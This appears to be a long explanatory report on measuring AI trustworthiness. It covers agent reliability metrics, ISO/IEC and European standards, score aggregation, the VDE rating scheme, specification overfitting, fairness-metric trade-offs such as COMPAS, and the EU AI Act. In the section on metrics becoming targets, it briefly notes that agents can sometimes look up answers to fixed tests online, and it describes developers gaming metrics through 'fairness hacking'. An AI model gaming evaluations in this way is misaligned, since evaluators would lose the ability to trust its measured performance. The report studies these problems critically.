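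To measure calibration, the tester groups tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 100 tasks and succeeds on 80, and is 60% confident on another 100 and succeeds on 60. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, which average 0.05. The calibration score is one minus this average, or 0.95.

To measure robustness, the tester divides the agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before the change and caps the result at one. An agent that falls from 90% to 72% when the tester rewords its instructions scores 0.80. An agent that stays at 50% scores 1.00, although it gets fewer tasks right than the first agent. Because the formula measures only stability, a buyer has to check accuracy separately.

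To measure consistency, the tester runs each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times each. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, though calibration improved noticeably. Most models coped well with deliberate technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond. Many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions, and all remained inconsistent from run to run.

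The customer-service test also shows how a repeatable measurement can go wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks, calibration looked clearly better without them. The faulty key had made agents look overconfident when they were confident and right. Any laboratory using the same key would have got the same misleading result.

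Standards bodies already offer some help with tests of this kind. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers classification systems, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal mathematical methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is broader. It adapts a general model of software quality to AI, dividing quality into characteristics and narrower sub-characteristics. Robustness, for example, comes under reliability. Its other additions for AI include transparency, user control, and "intervenability", an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs. The standard also recognises that AI systems, unlike most conventional software, will not always give correct results, so evaluators need to measure how often the systems are wrong.

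A quality model of this kind helps a buyer and a supplier check that they have not forgotten a property and that they define each one the same way. It doesn't specify how robust the product has to be. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), gives guidance on carrying out the evaluation.

### Repeating a test when outputs vary

Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. Developers can often prevent this by fixing the software versions and random numbers the system uses, but they may learn little from a test under those conditions about how the system behaves for customers. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, and still saw agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

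Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that standards should define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. A laboratory would first hold constant everything it could and record a baseline. It would then vary conditions that differ in real use, such as hardware or wording, and report how much the results changed. If one laboratory measured an accuracy of 91.2% and another 90.6%, the second would have reproduced the result as long as the difference fell within a range agreed in advance.

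This change is sensible because it requires the kind of repeatability that users need. People who rely on a medical system care much more about a stable error rate than about identical wording each time. But somebody has to decide how much variation is acceptable, and that depends on what the system is for.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set pass marks for every sector, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in moderating online content would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose disease. Most AI systems are also parts of larger systems. The harm from a wrong prediction of equipment failure, for instance, depends on how the operators respond.

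They suggest that general standards specify the methods and that separate documents for each sector add the thresholds. A document on clinical triage might use the general calibration test and require good calibration in each demographic group. A railway document could use the same test with different thresholds.

Rabanser and colleagues add that requirements should rise with a system's independence. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. Two buyers in the same sector could therefore need different thresholds for the same product.

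### Combining the components

Many buyers would prefer a single score. Suppose a laboratory scores two systems from 0 to 1 on accuracy, robustness and fairness. System A scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, and System B scores 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75.

| Rule for combining the scores | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.77 | 0.80 | B |
| Weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for robustness and fairness | 0.82 | 0.80 | A |
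| Lowest of the three scores | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |

A wins whenever accuracy gets more than half of the total weight, if robustness and fairness share the rest equally. No one can tell from the test results alone whether accuracy should get that much. A buyer with very uniform data might reasonably care most about accuracy, while one whose data changes every month might prefer B. A third buyer might refuse any system that scores below 0.78 for fairness, which would rule out B before any averaging.

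Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the laboratory constructs its scales. Suppose it reported robustness on a scale that starts at 0.5 instead of 0, as some statistical scores effectively do. A's 0.60 would become 0.80, and B's 0.85 would become 0.925. A would then win by 0.833 to 0.825, although neither system had changed. The fairness score also depends on which of several conflicting formulas the laboratory chose.

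Mehrotra and colleagues argue that no ground truth exists for converting a given level of performance or explainability into an amount of trustworthiness. A trustworthiness score cannot be checked against a known value the way a thermometer can be checked against the boiling point of water. They recommend that developers justify the properties they choose, the metrics they use and the way they combine them.

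### Real scoring schemes

In 2022 the VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, published VDE SPEC 90012, a rating scheme modelled on the energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022). The scheme grades a product from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It has no overall grade, so excellent privacy cannot make up for poor reliability. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) describes the scheme in detail.

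Within each of the five values, the scheme does use averages. An assessor grades indicators, converts the grades into numbers from 0 for A to 6 for G, and averages them into grades for several criteria. The criteria then count equally towards the grade for the value. Some indicators can override the average for their criterion. For example, a G on an indicator classed as essential gives the criterion a G.

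The next level has no such override, which can produce odd results. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose a developer never considered who might be harmed, chose no definition of fairness and did nothing else the first criterion covers, but had perfect grades on the other two. The scores would be 6, 0 and 0, which average to 2 and earn the product a C for fairness. A job applicant who saw that label would probably not guess that the product owed its C entirely to renewable energy and good working conditions for the people who labelled the data.

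The comparison with energy labels is also weaker than it looks. An energy label reports consumption, which has a physical unit, whereas the VDE's fairness grades for development depend mostly on what the developer has done and documented. For the highest grades, the developer must define fairness and use several metrics, chosen with the involvement of affected groups. The grades set no minimum score on those metrics, so a system with a large gap in results between men and women could in principle earn an A.

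VDE says its standards and testing procedures make requirements "measurable and comparable". The scheme's grades do this more for the developer's procedures than for the system's behaviour. Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge the judgement involved, quoting the report behind their method, according to which nobody can deduce the indicators from the values and each level needs new normative decisions.

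Rabanser and colleagues instead calculate overall reliability as the unweighted average of their scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues' separate safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one a severity of 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Many buyers would not regard four small slips as equal to one leak of customers' personal data. The individual metrics are the better guide here, and Rabanser and colleagues report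 rate and severity separately and advise users to look at them.

They also used a language model to judge whether violations had occurred, which they acknowledge raises its own concerns about reliability. Such judges are also measuring instruments, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines them using Jacobs and Wallach's categories.

A combined score is more useful for tracking one system over time. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a "trustworthiness level function" that combines a system's many requirements into one signal. A hospital could monitor that signal for decline after an update. As long as the weights stay fixed, this avoids some of the difficulty of comparing different products. The hospital would also need to monitor the components, because a rise in accuracy could offset a fall in fairness and leave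 the combined score unchanged.

Ferrario also imagines an airport authority that wants to buy two face-recognition systems from one vendor. The vendor charges more for one because it scores higher on an index of "system operational adequacy" that includes speed. The authority replies that passengers are standing in a queue anyway, so the extra speed is worth nothing to it. Both sides could accept every measurement and still disagree about the price, because the vendor chose what went into the index.

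### When the metric becomes the target

Measurements also change behaviour. Jacobs and Wallach discuss teacher scores that many American school districts used to distribute resources and decide which teachers to keep. Some schools then manipulated their scores, and teachers began to "teach to the test" instead of offering a richer curriculum. The scores became a worse guide to good teaching because people had a reason to raise them. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

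AI developers can do the same thing more easily, because they can train a system directly towards a metric. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on a specified metric but gets worse at its main task or on other specified metrics. An extreme example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is perfectly robust, because no attacker can change its output, but it is useless. Screening software that gave every applicant the same score would also pass the file-format test.

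Some cases are harder to catch. A developer might improve the software slightly for common kinds of CV and make it much worse for rare ones, such as those of people who trained abroad, yet average accuracy would hardly change.

Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an additional property such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the property. Sixteen of those 62 papers included no analysis that could have detected this kind of overfitting. Of the 74 papers, 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the metric when building a system.

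These figures measure how often researchers failed to look for the problem, not how often it occurred. The survey also selected heavily cited papers, and practice may have changed since 2023. But the danger is more than theoretical. Roth and colleagues cite earlier work by two of their team in which optimising for one set of metrics badly damaged performance on others.

The AI Act could add to the pressure, because its presumption of conformity gives providers a strong reason to aim for whatever a cited standard measures. According to Roth and colleagues, the Act relies on the assumptions that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately and that changing a system to meet the metric will not make it worse overall. Neither assumption is reliable. Most of the added pressure is still to come, since the European standards on accuracy and robustness are at an early stage, and the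 committee can still decide how much weight to put on any one metric.

One precaution is to test things the developer did not optimise for. Roth and colleagues recommend looking at several specified metrics together with a detailed analysis of the main task, such as performance in the worst-served group. Rabanser and colleagues suggest benchmarks that generate new variations of each task, partly because agents can sometimes look up the answers to a fixed test online. Developers cannot easily train a model on test data they have never seen. In July 2026 NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

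New data would not have exposed the error in the health-care software, though. Its developers had used cost as a measure of need, and they could have tested its cost predictions on thousands of new patients and found them accurate.

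## Why do measures of fairness conflict, and how do standards handle this?

Two auditors can measure the same system correctly and still disagree about whether it is fair if they use different fairness metrics, which are formulas for comparing a system's results across groups or individuals. In most realistic cases, no system can satisfy all the popular metrics at once. This makes fairness a harder problem than the one with the health-care software, whose developers could have avoided their mistake by finding a better measure of need.

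### Three fairness metrics

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the retailer's screening software treats two groups of applicants, A and B, equally. She sorts each group by whether the applicants were suitable and whether the software shortlisted them. Suitable applicants are true positives (TP) if shortlisted and false negatives (FN) if rejected. Unsuitable applicants are false positives (FP) if shortlisted and true negatives (TN) if rejected.

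| Metric | What has to be equal in both groups | Formula for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants who reach the shortlist | (TP + FP) / all applicants |
| Equal error rates | The share of unsuitable people who reach the shortlist (false positive rate, FPR), and the share of suitable people who do not (false negative rate, FNR) | FP / (FP + TN), and FN / (FN + TP) |
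| Equal predictive value | The share of shortlisted people who are suitable (positive predictive value, PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) |

Researchers also call equal error rates "equalised odds" and equal predictive value "predictive parity". The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of suitable people who reach the shortlist, or one minus the false negative rate. Some auditors compare only this rate and call the test "equality of opportunity".

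People have good reasons to care about each of these measures. An applicant who suspects employers have always passed over people like her will look at who gets shortlisted. A suitable applicant worries about being wrongly rejected. A recruiter wants a place on the shortlist to mean the same thing for both groups, since otherwise he has a reason to discount applicants from one group.

### A worked example

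Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B are suitable. The software shortlists 60% of the suitable people in each group, and 75% of the people it shortlists from each group are suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Shortlisted and suitable | 300 | 120 |
| Shortlisted but unsuitable | 100 | 40 |
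| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** (100 of 500) | **5%** (40 of 800) |

Members of group B could object that the software shortlists 16% of them but 40% of group A. They could also object that an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

The retailer might lower the bar for group B until the software shortlists 160 of the group's 800 unsuitable applicants and perhaps 160 of its 200 suitable ones. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20%. But suitable applicants would have an 80% chance of being shortlisted if they were in group B and only a 60% chance if they were in group A, so members of group A would have a complaint. The predictive value for group B would also fall to 50%, and recruiters might start to distrust that group's applicants.

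This assumes that people want the software to select them. If it selected people for fraud investigations instead, group A would have reason to object to the same percentages, because its innocent members would be four times as likely to be investigated.

### Why the conflict is unavoidable

The gap between 20% and 5% follows from simple algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, which here is the share of its applicants who are suitable, and let *N* be its size. The group has *pN* suitable people, so:

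- TP = TPR × *pN*
- FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV, because PPV is the suitable share of the shortlist
- FPR = FP / ((1 − *p*)*N*), because (1 − *p*)*N* people are unsuitable

Putting the first two lines into the third gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the example, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 20% and 5%.

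*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show that if the groups' base rates differ, a system with equal predictive value can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless its predictions are perfect. If everyone on the shortlist were suitable, 1 − PPV would be zero, and so would both groups' false positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

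- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who score 70%, 70% turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who turn out to be negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

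Let *x* be the average score of positive cases and *y* that of negative cases, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If *x* is less than 1, then *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *y*/(1 − *x*), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If *x* is 1, then *y* must be 0, which means prediction is perfect.

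The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the result applies equally to human decision-makers, so the retailer would face the same conflict if it returned to human recruiters.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers respond to a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as low risk about half as often as white defendants.

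Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk label had equal predictive value for both groups. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS scores were well calibrated. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that the factual claims of both ProPublica and Northpointe were correct. The error rates were also unequal at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who had argued that ProPublica counted people as high risk at too low a score.

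In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if predictive value and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, and a higher true positive rate raises the false positive rate in the equation.

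The harm depends on how courts use the risk rating. Suppose judges add 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated high risk, and the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another. People who would not have reoffended would then serve an average of 1.8 months longer in the first group than in the second (12 months × 0.15). A high-risk rating might be an advantage if it led to help with housing or addiction. Chouldechova limits her analysis to penalties for this reason, and stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

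### Softening the theorems

The theorems rule out exact equality, and Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result. A system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The approximate version matters because few people would call software unfair over a gap of half a percentage point.

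Some real cases may come close enough to satisfying all the measures at once. If group B's base rate in the worked example were 45% instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged, the false positive rates would be 20% and about 16%. If the base rates stayed at 50% and 20% but the software reached 95% on both predictive value and true positive rate, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. An auditor who tolerated a gap of five percentage points between the groups would pass both versions and fail the original. Andrew Bell and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, and found many models that roughly satisfied supposedly incompatible metrics on real datasets.

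Allowing some tolerance makes the theorems less alarming, but its size matters a great deal because a tolerance used for choosing whom to interview for a job may not be acceptable for setting prison sentences.

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued more radically that some of the metrics are not requirements of fairness at all. He imagined people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that uses only those biases to forecast how each coin will land. If the people are split between two rooms and one room has more coins that favour heads, the error rates will differ between the rooms, although the predictor treats nobody unfairly. Calibration is the only standard group metric that his example does not rule out as a requirement of fairness.

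This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. It helps less with COMPAS or the retailer, because people have no labels showing their chance of reoffending or of being good at a job. People also dispute how the groups came to have different "coins".

### Which metric to use

People who accept the theorems still disagree about which metric to give up. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require employers to hire people in equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

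*Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini et al., 2022) describes attempts to make the choice of fairness metric more systematic. One is the "Fairness Compass", a decision tree that leads from ethical principles to a metric through considerations such as the harm each kind of error causes and whether anyone can establish the true answer. Such a tree is useful because it records the reasons for a choice, but two people who start from different principles will still reach different metrics.

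The range of metrics also lets developers pick whichever one makes a system look fair. Meding (2025) warns of this "fairness hacking" in *It's complicated*. The supplier in the worked example could truthfully advertise equal predictive value without mentioning the false positive rates.

### Which groups and which data

After choosing a metric, an auditor must also decide which groups to compare. Software that treats men and women equally on average, and does the same for ethnic groups, may still treat women from one ethnic group badly.

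Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025) give an example involving wealth in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*. They trained classifiers on a well-known dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One, meant to give similar results for men and women within each occupation, predicted a high income for 28% of men and 24% of women. They then split the same people by capital gains, a rough sign of wealth. The classifier predicted a high income for 90% of men and 86% of women in the top 5%, compared with 24% of men and 22% of women in the rest.

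The classifier's results were nearly equal for men and women, but a huge gap remained between rich and poor. That gap may not be unfair, since wealthy people do tend to earn more and the classifier was meant to predict income. It would matter more if a bank used such predictions to decide who gets a loan. According to Roy and colleagues, EU law does not treat socio-economic status as a protected ground, although a 2019 comparison found that ten of the 27 member states protected a related ground.

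The data can also hide unfairness, because most metrics rely on records of who was actually suitable, and those records can be biased. ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), gives the example of arrest records, which exaggerate how often a group reoffends if the police arrest its members too readily.

Suppose the retailer's past managers underrated group B, so that 100 of the 800 applicants they rated unsuitable were actually suitable. If the software shortlisted these 100 at the same 5% rate as the other 700, it would have picked only five of them. In total, it would have shortlisted 125 of the group's 300 suitable applicants, or 42%, compared with 60% in group A. The auditor would still calculate 60% for both groups because she would be treating the managers' ratings as the truth, and she could not detect the error with any metric calculated from those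 ratings.

### What fairness is for

Some disputes would continue even with perfect data and an agreed metric. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind over job adverts on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness placed adverts in France without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm showed the advert for preschool teachers to an audience that was 93% women and the advert for mechanics to an audience that was 6% women. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equalities regulator both found Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminatory.

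Meta, which owns Facebook, told the French regulator that its algorithms try to reach the people most likely to be interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine, and it rejected the ruling. Both sides could accept the figures of 93% and 6% and still disagree, because Meta takes people's present interests as given in its defence, while a critic may think that job adverts should not reinforce a division of work that past discrimination helped create. A system could satisfy a version of Kleinberg and colleagues' balance condition, by giving equally interested men and women the same chance of seeing an advert, and still show the mechanics' jobs mostly to men.

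Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues sort such disagreements into three kinds. The first is between utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, and egalitarians, who care about how it is shared. The second is between people who judge a decision by its consequences and people who judge it by whether the decision-maker followed the right rules. Someone in the latter group might object to any use of an applicant's sex, even to close a gap between men and women. The third is between one standard for everybody and rules that fit local circumstances, which is a difficult choice for standards bodies.

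### What the standards require

None of the main documents on bias prescribes a universal metric or threshold. They differ mostly in how firmly they direct organisations to choose their own.

In TR 24027, ISO/IEC explain equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). Predictive value, the basis of Northpointe's defence, has no clause of its own. ISO/IEC describe finding the right metric for a given context as "the main challenge". They suggest that, before testing, an organisation can name the groups it will compare, justify its metrics and set the allowable difference between groups, which they call "delta". A system may count as sufficiently fair if the measured differences are within a small enough delta. Because TR 24027 is a technical report, it does not require organisations to do any of this.

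The final draft of the later technical specification TS 12791, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires an organisation, before evaluating a system, to set tolerances for how often it gives correct results. The organisation must justify the tolerances and record why it chose its metrics. If the system works better for some groups than others, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

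These tolerances concern correct results, so the specification favours measures based on error rates. It is less useful to someone who thinks unequal shortlisting is unfair even when the software makes no mistakes, although the organisation may still choose demographic parity as one of its metrics.

In its framework, NIST calls for AI that is "fair, with harmful bias managed". It acknowledges that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and uses, and that a system can still be unfair after its developers have reduced harmful bias. It asks organisations to evaluate fairness and document the results. IEEE 7003 (2024), a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineers' association IEEE, also focuses on process. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", which records how they have dealt with bias.

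The document with the greatest potential legal effect is prEN 18283, the draft European standard on bias, which opened for public comment in October 2026. If the Commission cites the final version, providers that follow it will gain a presumption of conformity. According to Napolitano, the draft recognises that developers cannot optimise every metric at once. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk they must choose and justify a metric, and they must set their error tolerances before testing. They record all this in a bias profile that becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

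| Document | Choice of metric | Size of the allowable difference |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Describes several, and suggests that the organisation justify its choice | Suggests fixing a margin before testing |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (final draft) | Organisation must record its reasons | Organisation must set and justify tolerances before evaluation |
| NIST framework 1.0 | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |
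| IEEE 7003 | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| prEN 18283 (draft) | Provider must choose and justify a metric for each risk | Provider must fix tolerances before testing |

The rule about fixing tolerances before testing is a sensible but incomplete defence against fairness hacking. It stops a supplier that finds false positive rates of 20% and 5% from then deciding that a 15-point difference is acceptable. But a supplier that already knows the base rates can use Chouldechova's equation to predict which metrics its software will fail, and avoid them from the start. An authority therefore has to read the justification critically. The final draft of TS 12791 suggests reporting several metrics together as another partial remedy.

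*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes an Indian standard, TEC 57050 (2023), that sets out how to assess and rate the fairness of AI systems and includes a certification process. A buyer might find a rating easier to use than a bias profile. But someone would still have to choose a metric, because a rating also depends on which differences count and how much.

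Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that TS 12791 and a European technical report on data governance avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to correct it, which they consider politically sensitive for an international body such as ISO. They think the European committee's task should be easier in one respect, because EU fundamental rights give it a common starting point. But it may still write something too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. According to Napolitano, the draft avoids rigidity by prescribing a procedure. Its usefulness to a provider will depend on how much it helps them choose a metric for a particular case, such as recruitment.

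The scope of DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as the retailer. This wording mentions only the wishes of the companies that make and use the system, though it doesn't exclude other kinds of bias. A job applicant, for example, may object to a bias that both companies accept.

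### Article 10 and discriminatory outputs

The draft standard is meant to support Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Under Article 10(2)(f), providers must examine this data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Under Article 10(2)(g), they must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. As adopted in 2024, the article also let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where they needed it for this purpose.

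Meding argues that the EU AI Act leaves a gap, since Article 10 covers a system's inputs while most fairness metrics assess its outputs. The Act does not define "bias", and Article 15(4) explicitly addresses biased outputs only for systems that keep learning after they go on sale, because those outputs could later become training data.

The worked example shows that checking a system's inputs can miss differences in its outputs. A provider could examine its data, find both groups well represented and every rating accurate, and have nothing to correct. The software would still shortlist 20% of the unsuitable people in group A and 5% of those in group B, because the groups have different base rates. Design decisions, such as where to set the cut-off score, can also disadvantage a group even when the data has no flaws.

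Meding's reading of Article 10 is persuasive, but other parts of the Act narrow the gap. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, whether those risks come from the data or elsewhere. The technical documentation must also include metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts". These provisions are less specific than Article 10, and a provider could satisfy them with very different amounts of testing.

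The draft standard would do more because, according to Napolitano, it requires tests of both the data and the system's outputs, though it only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. The provider of the retailer's software would have to compare shortlisting results across groups, but not check who was eventually hired. Meding cautions that a standard may not be able to demand more than the law it supports, so some providers may dispute the mandatory output tests. The committee could probably defend them by citing Article 9.

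Discriminatory outputs are also subject to older laws. EU discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of case:

- **Direct discrimination** means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It does not require any intention to discriminate.
- **Indirect discrimination** means using an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

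Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues argue that most algorithmic discrimination is probably indirect, because developers seldom tell a system to treat women or minorities worse. They describe the rule against indirect discrimination as open-ended and often hard to apply. A court must decide whether the disadvantage is serious enough and whether the employer's reasons justify it, and no single fairness metric settles either question.

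Discrimination law therefore covers much of what Article 10 leaves out, but a claim normally comes after someone has lost a job or a loan, whereas providers apply the AI Act's requirements before a product goes on sale. The claimant has to show that the rule affected her group disproportionately, but a rejected applicant usually knows only about her own rejection. In the Facebook case, Global Witness had to buy adverts and study who saw them before it had any evidence to bring to a regulator.

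A provider could therefore meet every requirement of the new standard and the retailer could still lose a discrimination case. The provider would have shown that the difference between the groups was within the tolerance the provider chose, but the court would ask whether the retailer needed to use software that produced that difference.

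## Can trustworthiness be objective if fairness is contested?

A provider can choose a fairness metric, justify it and test its system properly, and a critic can still reply that the result is just the provider's opinion with numbers attached. Behind that reply is an argument about trustworthiness as a whole:

1. Trustworthiness includes fairness.
2. Reasonable people disagree about what fairness requires, because they hold different values.
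3. A property is objectively measurable only if what counts as having it does not depend on the evaluator's values.
4. So trustworthiness is not objectively measurable.

If the argument is sound, it is awkward for standards bodies, because ISO and IEC define verification in terms of objective evidence. How awkward it is depends largely on what "objective" means.

### Three senses of "objective"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes objectivity as freedom from the influence of particular perspectives, value judgements, community bias and personal interests. These are different things, and a measurement can be free of one and full of another. Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, separates eight senses of the word and argues that none of them reduces to the rest. For trustworthiness, it is enough to distinguish three ideas:

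- **True whatever anyone thinks.** Douglas leaves this idea out of her eight senses, because nobody has a way to check whether a piece of knowledge is independent of all human knowers.
- **Repeatable by different assessors.** Anyone who follows the procedure gets the same result. Douglas calls this procedural objectivity, and her example is a multiple-choice exam, which gets the same mark from every marker who has the answer key.
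- **Free of values.** No moral or political judgement enters the reasoning at any point.

The exam can give repeatable results and still depend on values, because whoever set it chose the questions and the pass mark. Douglas points out that a rigid procedure removes the marker's personal judgement but still contains its designers' values, especially in its thresholds.

Douglas also distinguishes being value-free from what she calls detachment, which means not letting values take the place of evidence. A tester who ignores failed runs because he wants the product to pass is not detached. But a tester can make the value judgement that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm and still report honestly how often each happens. Douglas thinks scientists who try to be completely value-free end up hiding their value judgements, so nobody else can examine them.

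A standard needs to be repeatable, so that an authority can reproduce the provider's result, and detached, so that the result doesn't depend on what the provider wants. Ordinary safety standards meet both requirements even though they involve value judgments. A legal limit on lead in drinking water depends partly on how much harm people are willing to tolerate, but two laboratories can still agree on whether a sample exceeds it.

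Trustworthiness can be objective in one sense even if fairness is contested. If "objective" means free of values, no measure that includes fairness is objective, but standards don't need that kind of objectivity. If it means repeatable, the result must not vary with the evaluator's values. A standard can achieve this by fixing the value judgements in advance, though the result still depends on those judgements.

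### Taking fairness out of the definition

A standards body could avoid the problem by leaving fairness out of its list of characteristics, as ISO/IEC did. Mehrotra and colleagues report that earlier researchers counted fairness, reliability and safety among the properties relevant to trust, but a committee can define its terms differently.

For some systems, it is reasonable to leave fairness out of trustworthiness or give it little weight. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), AI systems do not all need the same degree of accuracy or fairness. Each has its own "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements it must meet to do its job. Software that looks for cracks in railway track could have a profile with almost no fairness requirements.

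By contrast, a profile for the retailer's screening software that left out fairness might still include reliability, security and privacy. The software could meet all of those requirements and keep detailed logs while consistently rejecting most of the suitable applicants from one group. The retailer would have most of the assurance it wanted. The applicants would know that their data was safe and that the software had worked reliably, but not whether it had treated them fairly.

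Fairness would also still count under ISO/IEC's own definition, because applicants are stakeholders who expect fair treatment. A supplier could exclude fairness only by ignoring them. It would be more honest to call the product "reliable and secure" than "trustworthy", since that is a narrower claim and easier to check.

### Letting the law decide

People disagree about how fast it is safe to drive down a street, but once the law sets a limit of 50 km/h, a camera can measure speeding even if the disagreement continues. If discrimination law did the same for fairness, assessors within a jurisdiction could apply the legal definition without having to settle the philosophical question.

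The law settles part of the dispute over fairness. It names the protected characteristics and forbids employers to mark down applicants for being women. An assessor can test for that fairly directly, for example by changing the sex on a CV and seeing whether the score falls.

Indirect discrimination is harder to assess because its lawfulness depends on the aims of a practice and the alternatives to it. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, argue that Germany's equal treatment act offers only a rough basis for assessing such risks. A court can judge necessity and proportionality by looking back at the details of one case, but Orwat and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn this test into general rules for testing software in advance.

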